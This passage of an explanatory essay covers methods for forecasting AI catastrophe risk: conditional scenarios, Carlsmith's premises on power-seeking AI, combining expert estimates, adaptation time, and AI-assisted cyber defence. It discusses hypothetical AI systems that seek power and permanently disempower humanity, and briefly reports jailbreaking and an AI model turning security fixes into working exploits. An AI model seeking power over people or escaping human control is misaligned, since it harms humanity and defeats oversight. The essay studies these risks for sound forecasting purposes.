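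As with forecasters A and B, the figures fit either explanation. Suppose strong coping prevents every catastrophe. If weak coping leads to catastrophe 20% of the time at either pace, the chance of weak coping must rise from 10% to 50%. If weak coping is instead 25% likely at either pace, the chance that it leads to catastrophe must rise from 8% to 40%. The forecasters' comments about lost time suggest that coping explains some of the increase, but they don't show how much.

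### Fixing society's response

A survey can instead fix how hard society tries to manage the risks and leave the pace of AI open, as the study of 272 experts and 24 AI risks did. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. *New paper*, the researchers' announcement, defines a catastrophe much more broadly than LEAP does, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

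When the experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, only five of the 24 risks remained above 10%, but all 24 were still above 5%. The experts expected these efforts to help, but the counts don't show by how much. A risk that fell from 11% to 9% and one that fell from 30% to 6% would both count as having dropped below 10%.

### A study that varied both parts

Another study stated both what AI could do and which safeguards were in place. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They considered 13 scenarios for what AI could do. The median expert's answers included:

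| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

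Giving half of non-experts this ability raised the experts' risk estimate by 0.95 percentage points, and adding the safeguards lowered it by 0.85 points, about nine tenths of the increase. The experts also expected the safeguards to bring the risk close to its original level if AI gave only 10% of non-experts this ability.

This is the clearest evidence that a low risk estimate can depend on society's response, but it doesn't isolate society's ability to cope. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, controls on AI models limit the spread of a capability, while screening orders is a form of adaptation. The 0.4% estimate is conditional on both, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also averages over other parts of the response, such as how quickly health services would contain an outbreak.

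The experts' forecast of AI capability was wrong. Most expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the laboratory test, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* and the institute's summary. A reader who had seen only the 0.3% estimate wouldn't have known that the experts who gave it thought this ability was probably years away. When they assumed AI already had it, their estimate was five times higher.

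However, a later survey suggests that people don't always change their estimates as much as their conditional forecasts imply. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. AI had already passed the virology test, yet their median estimate was still 0.3%. The median was 0.2% among those who answered a second time after learning that language models hadn't significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial.

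The 77 forecasters may have given the virology test less weight than the earlier experts did, or thought that safeguards had improved. When the test result was still hypothetical, it was also good evidence of rapid progress in general, since few people expected it so soon. Once it had happened, forecasters could look at what the models did in practice.

### Carlsmith's six premises

All these surveys asked for the total risk under each condition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and multiplies their probabilities. The catastrophe is one where AI systems gain power over people in ways nobody intended.

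The systems in the argument outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment combined superforecasters' answers to the same premises, which appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

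| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
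| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith's. Their low overall estimate therefore came from the last three premises, not from expecting slow progress.

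Much of the difference concerns whether people would contain dangerous systems. When explaining the 65% for the fourth premise, Carlsmith mentioned that earlier failures might serve as warnings and that companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise 40%, allowing for the possibility that the world "gets its act together" after serious damage. But these probabilities also depend on how capable the systems are. A superforecaster might give the fifth premise 5% because they are confident in governments or because they doubt that any AI system could take over.

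The last premise is partly moral because it concerns whether a future under AI control would be bad. Without that premise, the chance of humanity permanently losing power is 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% on the superforecasters'. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from a factor of about 25 to about ten.

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. Optimistic and pessimistic probabilities for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which arguments came to mind. Carlsmith also thought paths to catastrophe outside the six premises might add a percentage point or two. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

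### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

The superforecasters also put the overall probability that all six premises were true at 1%, about five times the product of their median answers. This could mean that multiplying many steps made the risk look too small, but the gap could also arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product.

Suppose that three people judge two premises:

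| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Y | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Z | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, while the median of the three products is 9%. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake or giving inconsistent answers. To learn whether the superforecasters' direct estimates differed from their products, a researcher would have to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

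Some people give an overall estimate that differs from the product of their answers to the individual premises. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave answers that multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Some of that difference could come from paths to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

Good Judgment asked superforecasters whether the product of their answers on the six premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly. This is a better comparison because both probabilities come from the same person and concern the same event. But they had already thought through the premises by then, so their responses can't show what they would have said without splitting the question.

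Carlsmith tried a similar check by combining the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. Versions framed around avoiding catastrophe gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it. The agreement is only weak evidence that the format made no difference, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the answers consistent and had grown used to the six premises.

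### Condition, format and respondents

Two risk estimates can differ because they assume different conditions, because researchers asked the question in different ways, or because different people answered. Many comparisons change more than one of these:

| Comparison | Estimates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts under slow and rapid progress, by 2100 | 2% and 10% | Condition |
| Biosecurity experts without and with safeguards | 1.25% and 0.4% | Condition |
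| LEAP's experts and the public on a major AI disaster by 2050 | 62% and 35% | Respondents |
| Carlsmith's product and the superforecasters' product | 5.1% and 0.2% | Respondents, date of the forecast and use of medians |
| Carlsmith's product and the superforecasters' overall estimate | 5.1% and 1% | Respondents, date of the forecast and format |
| The superforecasters' product and their overall estimate | 0.2% and 1% | Format and use of medians |

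Carlsmith's 5% is the product of his probabilities for separate premises, whereas the superforecasters' 1% is a direct estimate. The two figures differ by a factor of five, but the superforecasters' answers to the separate premises imply a much larger disagreement, which the difference in format partly hides.

The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Their overall 1% divided by the 80% they gave the first premise is only about 1.3%, assuming that the systems Carlsmith describes exist by 2070. This gap is not clear evidence of a format effect, because the two estimates differ in much more than how Good Judgment asked the question. The 6% covers another 130 years and concerns a different kind of AI, which the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070.

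LEAP's forecasts and the study of 24 risks also seem to conflict. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 85%. LEAP's experts implied only about a 16% chance of a major AI disaster by 2031, even though 50 deaths would count as one. The two groups may disagree, or listing 24 risks separately may have raised the estimates, as support theory predicts. The risks may also overlap heavily, so that one disaster counts under several headings. Some may involve gradual harms that wouldn't count as an event in LEAP's survey.

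### The closest test of format

None of these studies isolates the effect of splitting a question about AI risk into parts. The closest is a survey in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) about epidemics that one person or a very small group might cause deliberately. Six experts and five superforecasters gave ranges for each part of a model, such as how many people have the relevant training and how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic. An online tool multiplied the parts and showed each of them the result. They then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's.

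Several reviewers adjusted the model's result somewhat, but Righetti found that the model approximated their final views well. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% without further advances in AI, and 0.6% if AI gave people much more help and nobody added safeguards. Righetti's own estimates were 0.15% and 1%.

This design allows a comparison of direct and multiplied estimates by the same people for the same event, which isn't possible with the superforecasters' published medians. But the reviewers saw the product just before giving their final answer, and they had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning. Both would tend to make their answers more similar. The close match therefore doesn't show that they would have given similar estimates if asked for the total first.

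Armstrong, MacGregor and their colleagues tested splitting questions directly, but with factual quantities such as tobacco production. The 2023 extinction survey that Bouchard cites varied how people expressed probabilities and which examples they saw, but didn't split the question.

A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to two groups, one estimating the total risk and the other estimating only its parts. Both groups would use the same date, capability scenario and definition of harm. Researchers would then combine each person's estimates of the parts into a total and compare the groups' medians. For a catastrophe by 2100, this would show whether splitting the estimate changes the answer, but not which answer is more accurate. Researchers could compare accuracy sooner by running the same experiment on next year's cybercrime losses.

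## Combining the parts into one risk estimate

Once a forecaster has probabilities for capability, coping and harm, the formula for total risk combines them into one figure. The example below uses invented numbers. "Harm" means one particular AI catastrophe by a fixed date.

| AI progress and coping | Chance of this pace | Chance of this coping at this pace | Chance of harm | Contribution to total risk |
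|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, strong | 70% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.28% |
| Slow, weak | 70% | 20% | 3% | 0.42% |
| Fast, strong | 30% | 40% | 4% | 0.48% |
| Fast, weak | 30% | 60% | 20% | 3.60% |
| **Total** | | | | **4.78%** |

Each contribution is the product of the three numbers before it. Fast progress with weak coping has only an 18% chance but accounts for three quarters of the total risk. The risk is 1% if progress is slow and 13.6% if it is fast.

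### Treating speed and coping as unrelated

A forecaster might estimate the chance of strong coping only once, for the future in general. In this example, the chance is 80% in the slow scenario and 40% in the fast one, for a weighted average of 68%. Using 68% in both scenarios gives a total risk of 3.65%, which is about a quarter too low.

The average is correct, but it is too low for the slow scenario and too high for the fast one, and these errors don't cancel out. Strong coping removes 2.5 percentage points of risk if progress is slow and 16 points if it is fast, so overestimating it in the fast scenario matters much more. The size of the error is

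P(slow) × P(fast) × (difference in the chance of strong coping) × (difference in how much risk it removes)

or 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 13.5 points, which is 1.13 points. If either difference were zero, the shortcut would be harmless.

The mistake gets worse when the capability forecast changes. Suppose new test results persuade the forecaster to double the chance of fast progress to 60%. The total risk rises from 4.78% to 8.56%. But if the forecaster uses the slow scenario's 80% chance of strong coping throughout, the total is only 4.72%, and the forecaster would report almost no change in risk. The risk would actually stay at 4.78% only if strong coping in the fast scenario were about 79% likely instead of 40%.

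AI could also make strong coping more likely, for example by helping defenders find and repair software flaws. If the chance of fast progress goes back to 30%, but fast progress now comes with a 90% chance of strong coping, the total risk falls to 2.38%. Strong coping is then 83% likely on average, and using that average in both scenarios would give 2.66%, which is too high.

| Chance of fast progress | Strong coping if slow | Strong coping if fast | Total risk |
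|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 4.78% |
| 30% | 68% | 68% | 3.65% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 8.56% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 4.72% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% | 2.38% |

Splitting a forecast can therefore raise or lower it, depending mostly on what the forecaster thinks fast progress does to coping.

Many published models of AI risk leave such connections out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and concludes that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which is "rarely justified". One reason is the work involved, since five inputs form ten pairs that might be connected and ten inputs form 45. Even this small example has seven inputs and 21 pairs, which is a good reason to keep a model simple and think hard about the few connections that matter.

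### Warning time and response time

Fast AI progress might make society less able to cope simply because institutions run out of time to prepare. Suppose they need five years to prepare for a new hazard, which has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year it is present before they are ready, and no chance afterwards. With six years' warning, they finish a year early. If AI advances twice as fast, they get only three years' warning, so the hazard arrives two years before they are ready. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in both years is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the faster progress adds 3.96 percentage points to the risk.

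In this model, cutting the warning from ten years to five makes no difference, but each year lost below five adds almost two points to the risk estimate. Society could therefore cope well with several increases in the speed of AI and then badly with the next, because the earlier ones had used up its spare time. A good record at the old pace is weak evidence of how it would cope with less than five years' warning.

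In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of warning time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous use of AI and ends when models capable of it become widely available. The buffer is temporary because the cost of reproducing a capability soon falls, as it did with GPT-3. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier or delaying its spread.

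Toner argues against trying to stop the spread permanently, because authorities would have to monitor more and more people as the necessary equipment got cheaper. Toner would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defences, but doubts that this would work if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years. This argument covers only people's misuse of AI. Toner is less hopeful about adapting to systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that problem.

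For hacking, the measured part of the buffer is much shorter than the years in the example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

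Suppose a hospital needs a year to overhaul its security and starts when the first closed model with a new hacking ability comes out. If attackers get that ability eight months later, the middle of AISI's 2025 range, the hospital is exposed for four months. If they get it after five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, the hospital is exposed for six and a half. Shortening the gap by less than a third therefore lengthens the dangerous period by more than 60%.

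Faster progress by the leading companies doesn't necessarily shorten this gap. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. If those jumps are hard to copy, the gap could widen. If open-weight models stay six months behind, defenders will have the same amount of time to prepare for more new attacks.

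### Weaknesses of the timing model

Small changes to the timing model make a large difference to the added risk:

| Assumption | Added risk |
|---|---|
| Six years' warning | 0% |
| Three years' warning | 3.96% |
| Three years' warning, with protection improving steadily over the five years of preparation | 0.8% |
| Six years' warning, but institutions wait two years before starting | 2% |
| Three or nine years' warning, each equally likely | 1.98% |

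The original version underestimates the value of half-finished work, since a country that has prepared for three years is usually safer than one that hasn't started. It also assumes the work begins earlier than is likely. In the six historical cases, institutions took a median of 32 years to respond after the first evidence of a hazard, and much of that time passed before anyone with power tried to act. The last row shows why an average isn't enough. Half of the possible futures contain a two-year gap, even though the average of three and nine years is six, which seems safe.

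The risk model also assumes that the response can't change the deadline. Epoch AI reports that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Publishing those fixes gave attackers the information they needed, so the response itself shortened the time available.

Adding the 3.96% to the 4.78% in the main example would count some harm twice, because the 20% risk under fast progress and weak coping already includes harm that happens while institutions are unprepared. The timing model is more useful for estimating the chance of strong coping. Suppose a forecaster thinks institutions are equally likely to take one, two, four, five or eight years to respond. With six years' warning, they finish in time in four of the five cases, or 80%. With three years' warning,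 they do so in two of the five, or 40%. The main example uses these two figures. Someone who disagrees with the 40% can say whether they expect a different warning time or a different response time.

### AI used for defence

Fast AI progress could help society cope, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Just Security points out that the abilities that let Anthropic's Mythos model exploit software flaws also let it find and repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws. Its 11 founding partners included Apple and Amazon Web Services. The arrangement delays attackers but may not stop them, and at least one group has gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor.

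*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) supports early access but argues that defenders could easily waste the time it gives them. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Developers have to test every repair, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Hospitals, water companies and port authorities also often lack the staff to use a powerful AI model even if they have access, and security companies have little incentive to build products for them.

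Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's experience with COVID-19. Strict controls stopped the virus from spreading widely for about two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, and many died when the controls ended. To avoid a similar outcome, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for AI tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

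Governments' priorities so far are a reason for doubt. Aspen Digital says governments have put restricting AI models ahead of helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves. In June 2026, the heads of the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies urged companies to act within months, not years. A hospital that needs a year to act can't follow that advice without help.

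The effect of fast progress on coping may therefore differ between organisations. A 90% chance of coping well could be reasonable for a large software company with early access to the best models, while 40% could still be too high for a small hospital. A forecaster who needs one figure should base it on the organisations whose failure would cause the harm in question. If the concern is patients dying because a hospital has lost its records, Apple's defences matter only to the extent that hospitals use Apple's software.

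Some detailed models leave out defenders' reactions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks such as phishing and ransomware. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Experts or AI systems estimated how these four factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard security problems. The models hold defences constant as AI improves, partly because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

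This is similar to keeping the 80% figure for strong coping in the fast scenario. The estimates could be too high if AI mainly helps defenders, or too low if a flood of attacks overwhelms them. The models also assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they leave out the effect of companies' safeguards.

### Rules that slow AI down

A rule that slows AI development changes the first probability in the formula, the chance of fast progress. If the rule cuts that chance from 30% to 20%, the total in the main example falls from 4.78% to 3.52%. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the rule modifies capability and isn't adaptation, so it gives the forecaster no reason to raise the chance of strong coping under fast progress.

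That chance may even need to be lower, because fast progress despite the rule would be a sign of weak institutions. Lowering it from 40% to 35% brings the total back up to 3.68%, so the rule still helps, but a little less than it first seemed.

Competent institutions can produce a link between slow progress and strong coping even if speed has no effect on coping. Suppose a country is equally likely to have good regulators or bad ones:

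| | Chance of fast progress | Chance of strong coping at either pace |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulators | 20% | 80% |
| Bad regulators | 40% | 40% |

The chance of strong coping is then 63% if progress is slow and 53% if it is fast, because fast progress is a sign of bad regulators. A forecast of total risk should include this difference, but a government's case for slowing AI should not, because slower progress wouldn't make regulators more competent.

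In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to handle such cases by adding the shared cause to the model. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. In the main example, arrows would run from AI progress to coping, and from both to harm. If the quality of regulators were added, arrows would run from it to AI progress and to coping.

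A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, but AI progress and institutions affect each other. A forecaster can get around this by dividing time into steps, so that regulators in 2027 affect AI in 2028, which affects regulators in 2029. But each step needs its own probabilities, and according to Jackson and colleagues, adding such reactions to a model greatly increases the number of estimates it needs. For many purposes, it may be more practical to keep a simple model and update it often.

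### Combining several people's estimates

Multiplying a group's medians can give a misleading total, as with the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises. Suppose forecaster A gives fast progress a 10% chance and puts the risk if it happens at 20%, while forecaster B gives 80% and 2.5%. Both put the overall risk at 2%, but multiplying the medians, 45% and 11.25%, gives 5.1%.

The product combines part of A's view with part of B's, and nobody in the group holds that combined view. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported AI's share of all catastrophic risk, it avoided this problem by calculating the share for each respondent before taking the median.

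Another problem, Murray and colleagues note, is that people's best guesses tend to be the values they think most likely, and combining these values across experts and factors is "statistically unsound". Suppose an expert thinks 100 attacks are most likely next year, but that there could be as few as 50 or as many as 1,000. A common formula estimates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. This gives about 242 attacks.

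If the same expert thinks each attack will most likely cost $100,000, with a range from $50,000 to $1 million, the average cost is about $242,000. Multiplying the best guesses for the number of attacks and the cost of each gives total damage of $10 million. Multiplying the averages gives about $58 million, if the number and cost are unrelated. The best guesses leave out the small chance of very large numbers, and multiplying them makes the error worse.

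### Carrying ranges through the calculation

Murray and colleagues asked each of their nine human experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces one calculation with thousands of slightly different ones:

1. Choose one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every input from that expert's ranges.
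3. Calculate the total.
4. Repeat many times and report how the totals are spread out.

Taking all the inputs in each round from one expert avoids mixing different experts' views, but it doesn't capture every connection within that expert's view. For example, an expert may think more criminals would attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and the researchers say they don't measure that link.

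Such links can change the range a lot. The table below shows the total risk in the main example for different values of two inputs, with the others unchanged:

| Chance of fast progress | Strong coping if fast: 60% | Strong coping if fast: 40% | Strong coping if fast: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.94% | 2.26% | 2.58% |
| 30% | 3.82% | 4.78% | 5.74% |
| 50% | 5.70% | 7.30% | 8.90% |

If the forecaster believes that any evidence for faster progress would also be evidence of weaker coping, perhaps because a race between companies would cause both, the plausible totals run from 1.94% to 8.90%. If the forecaster instead believes that evidence for faster progress would be evidence of better defences, the totals run from 2.58% to 5.70%. The middle estimate is 4.78% in both cases. If that estimate has a 50% chance of being right and each end of the range has a 25% chance, the average total is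 5.10% in the first case and 4.46% in the second.

A range doesn't help if the forecaster makes it too narrow. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested", so a narrow range for society's ability to cope would need unusually good evidence. Murray and colleagues warn that their experts' ranges, which cover uncertainty about average damage, may miss a rare attack far worse than any before it. They suggest modelling extreme events separately, and note that a government may care more about the chance that damage exceeds some limit than about the average.

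The choice of expert can matter as much as the ranges. Human experts and an AI model playing five different experts both supplied estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The AI's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in the final results the increase in damage from AI was much larger with the human experts' estimates, in some cases over ten times as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

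### Finding the input that matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs have the greatest effect on the total. The simplest kind moves one input at a time from the lowest plausible value to the highest. For the main example, again with invented ranges:

| Input | Range | Total risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast progress | 10% to 50% | 2.26% to 7.30% | 5.04 points |
| Harm if progress is fast and coping weak | 10% to 30% | 2.98% to 6.58% | 3.60 points |
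| Strong coping if progress is fast | 60% to 20% | 3.82% to 5.74% | 1.92 points |
| Harm if progress is fast and coping strong | 2% to 8% | 4.54% to 5.26% | 0.72 points |
| Harm if progress is slow and coping weak | 1% to 6% | 4.50% to 5.20% | 0.70 points |
| Harm if progress is slow and coping strong | 0.1% to 1% | 4.56% to 5.06% | 0.50 points |
| Strong coping if progress is slow | 90% to 70% | 4.61% to 4.96% | 0.35 points |

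This forecaster should spend the most time on the chance of fast progress and almost none on how well society copes with slow progress. These priorities depend on the forecaster's range for each input as well as on the formula. They could be different for a forecaster who was fairly sure about the pace of AI but had no idea how dangerous it would be.

Changing one input at a time can also hide how inputs interact. Lowering the chance of strong coping under fast progress from 60% to 20% adds 1.92 percentage points to the risk estimate when fast progress has a 30% chance, but 3.84 points when it has a 60% chance. If evidence of fast progress accumulates, the coping forecast therefore matters more, even if institutions have not changed.

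Murray and colleagues used two more advanced methods that account for this better. One, Borgonovo's delta, measures how much the whole distribution of possible totals would change, on average, if someone learned the true value of one input. In their nine models, the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so learning the true value of any one of them would reduce it only a little.

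The other method, Shapley values, divides the increase in risk that AI causes among a model's factors. When a model multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the damage would triple, with the extra attackers responsible for 63% of the increase and the higher success rate for 37%. The main cause varied across the nine models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. An input can account for much of the increase without being very uncertain, so the two methods can rank inputs differently.

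Neither method shows whether the model is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank possible policies in the same order, which may matter more than whether they agree on the total. The main example fails this check. Suppose a government could, for the same cost, either cut the chance of fast progress by ten points or raise the chance of strong coping under fast progress by ten points. In the original version, slowing AI lowers the risk by 1.26 points and better coping lowers it by 0.48. In the version where AI strengthens defence, slowing AI lowers the risk by 0.46 points and better coping still lowers it by 0.48. To choose between these policies, the government would first need to find out whether fast progress makes coping harder or easier.

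## Finding what experts disagree about

Tests of AI models can help settle a disagreement about how capable AI will become, but they may not help settle one about the consequences.

With only two people, a simple way to tell the difference is to swap their answers. Karger and colleagues invent two forecasters of US economic growth in 2030. Call them C and D:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
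|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| D | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

If D accepted C's 40% chance of rapid AI progress but kept its own growth forecasts, D's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap with C. If D instead accepted C's growth forecasts but kept its own 10% chance, its overall forecast would fall to 2.6% and the gap would widen slightly. C and D therefore disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

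### Dividing the variance into four parts

For a larger group, Karger and colleagues divide up the variance of all the outcomes its members consider possible. They imagine choosing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's range. Repeating this many times gives a spread of growth rates, and they calculate how much of the spread comes from each of the three choices.

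Suppose the standard deviation of both C's and D's forecasts is 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. C supplies four fifths of that probability, so C's views get 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario and D's get 20%. In the other scenario, the weights are 40% and 60%.
2. Each person is unsure about growth even within a scenario. Squaring the standard deviations and weighting them by scenario gives 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36, or 0.47.
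3. C and D also disagree about growth within each scenario. The variance between their forecasts is 0.64 if progress is rapid and 0.04 otherwise, for a weighted average of 0.19.
4. Using the weights from step 1, expected growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise, a difference of 5.36 points. Each person is unsure which scenario will happen. This adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36² for C and 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36² for D, an average of 4.74.
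5. C and D disagree about the chance of rapid progress. Their answers are each 15 percentage points from the average, which adds 0.15² × 5.36², or 0.65.

| Part of the variance | What it measures | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% |
| Within scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% |
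| Between scenarios, within forecasters | Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 11% |

Most of the variance comes from C's and D's own uncertainty. Their disagreement about AI progress contributes more than three times as much variance as their disagreement about growth, which is consistent with the result of swapping their answers.

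### Growth and employment under rapid progress

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who answered were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

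The median forecasts for around 2050 were:

| Group | Annual growth, overall | Annual growth if progress is rapid | Participation, overall | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62% in February 2026, and economists expected it to fall to 59.2% even under slow AI progress. Under rapid progress, they expected it to be 4.2 points lower still, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in that scenario, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

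These medians hide a lot of disagreement. For growth under rapid progress, the middle half of economists' forecasts ran from 3.0% to 4.5%, and the middle half of AI experts' from 3.1% to 10%.

The variance in forecasts of participation in 2050 divides up like this:

| Group | People's own uncertainty | Disagreement within scenarios | Disagreement about the scenarios' chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
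| AI experts | 37.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| Economists and AI experts together | 48.1% | 51.5% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 74.3% | 25.4% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI rather than how fast it will progress. Their other results show the same pattern. In economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.3%.

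Variance squares every difference, which makes the contrast between 51.5% and 0.4% look larger than it is. Taking the square root converts the variance back to percentage points. Experts' forecasts of participation within a scenario typically differed from the average by about 4.9 points, while their different views on the chance of rapid progress moved their forecasts by about 0.4 points. By this measure, disagreement about the consequences was about 11 times as large, not 130 times.

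A comparison with LEAP supports the same conclusion. LEAP's economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Their median chance of rapid progress was 20%, twice the figure in the main survey, and their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 3.0% instead of 2.5%. But they also expected about half a percentage point more growth in every scenario than the main survey's respondents did. Swapping the two groups' median answers, as with C and D, suggests that their different expectations of AI progress explain only about a quarter of the difference in their growth forecasts.

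### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Karger and colleagues contrast their result with the view of the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters mostly agree about how quickly businesses adopt AI and how well it can replace human work, but have very different expectations of the AI itself.

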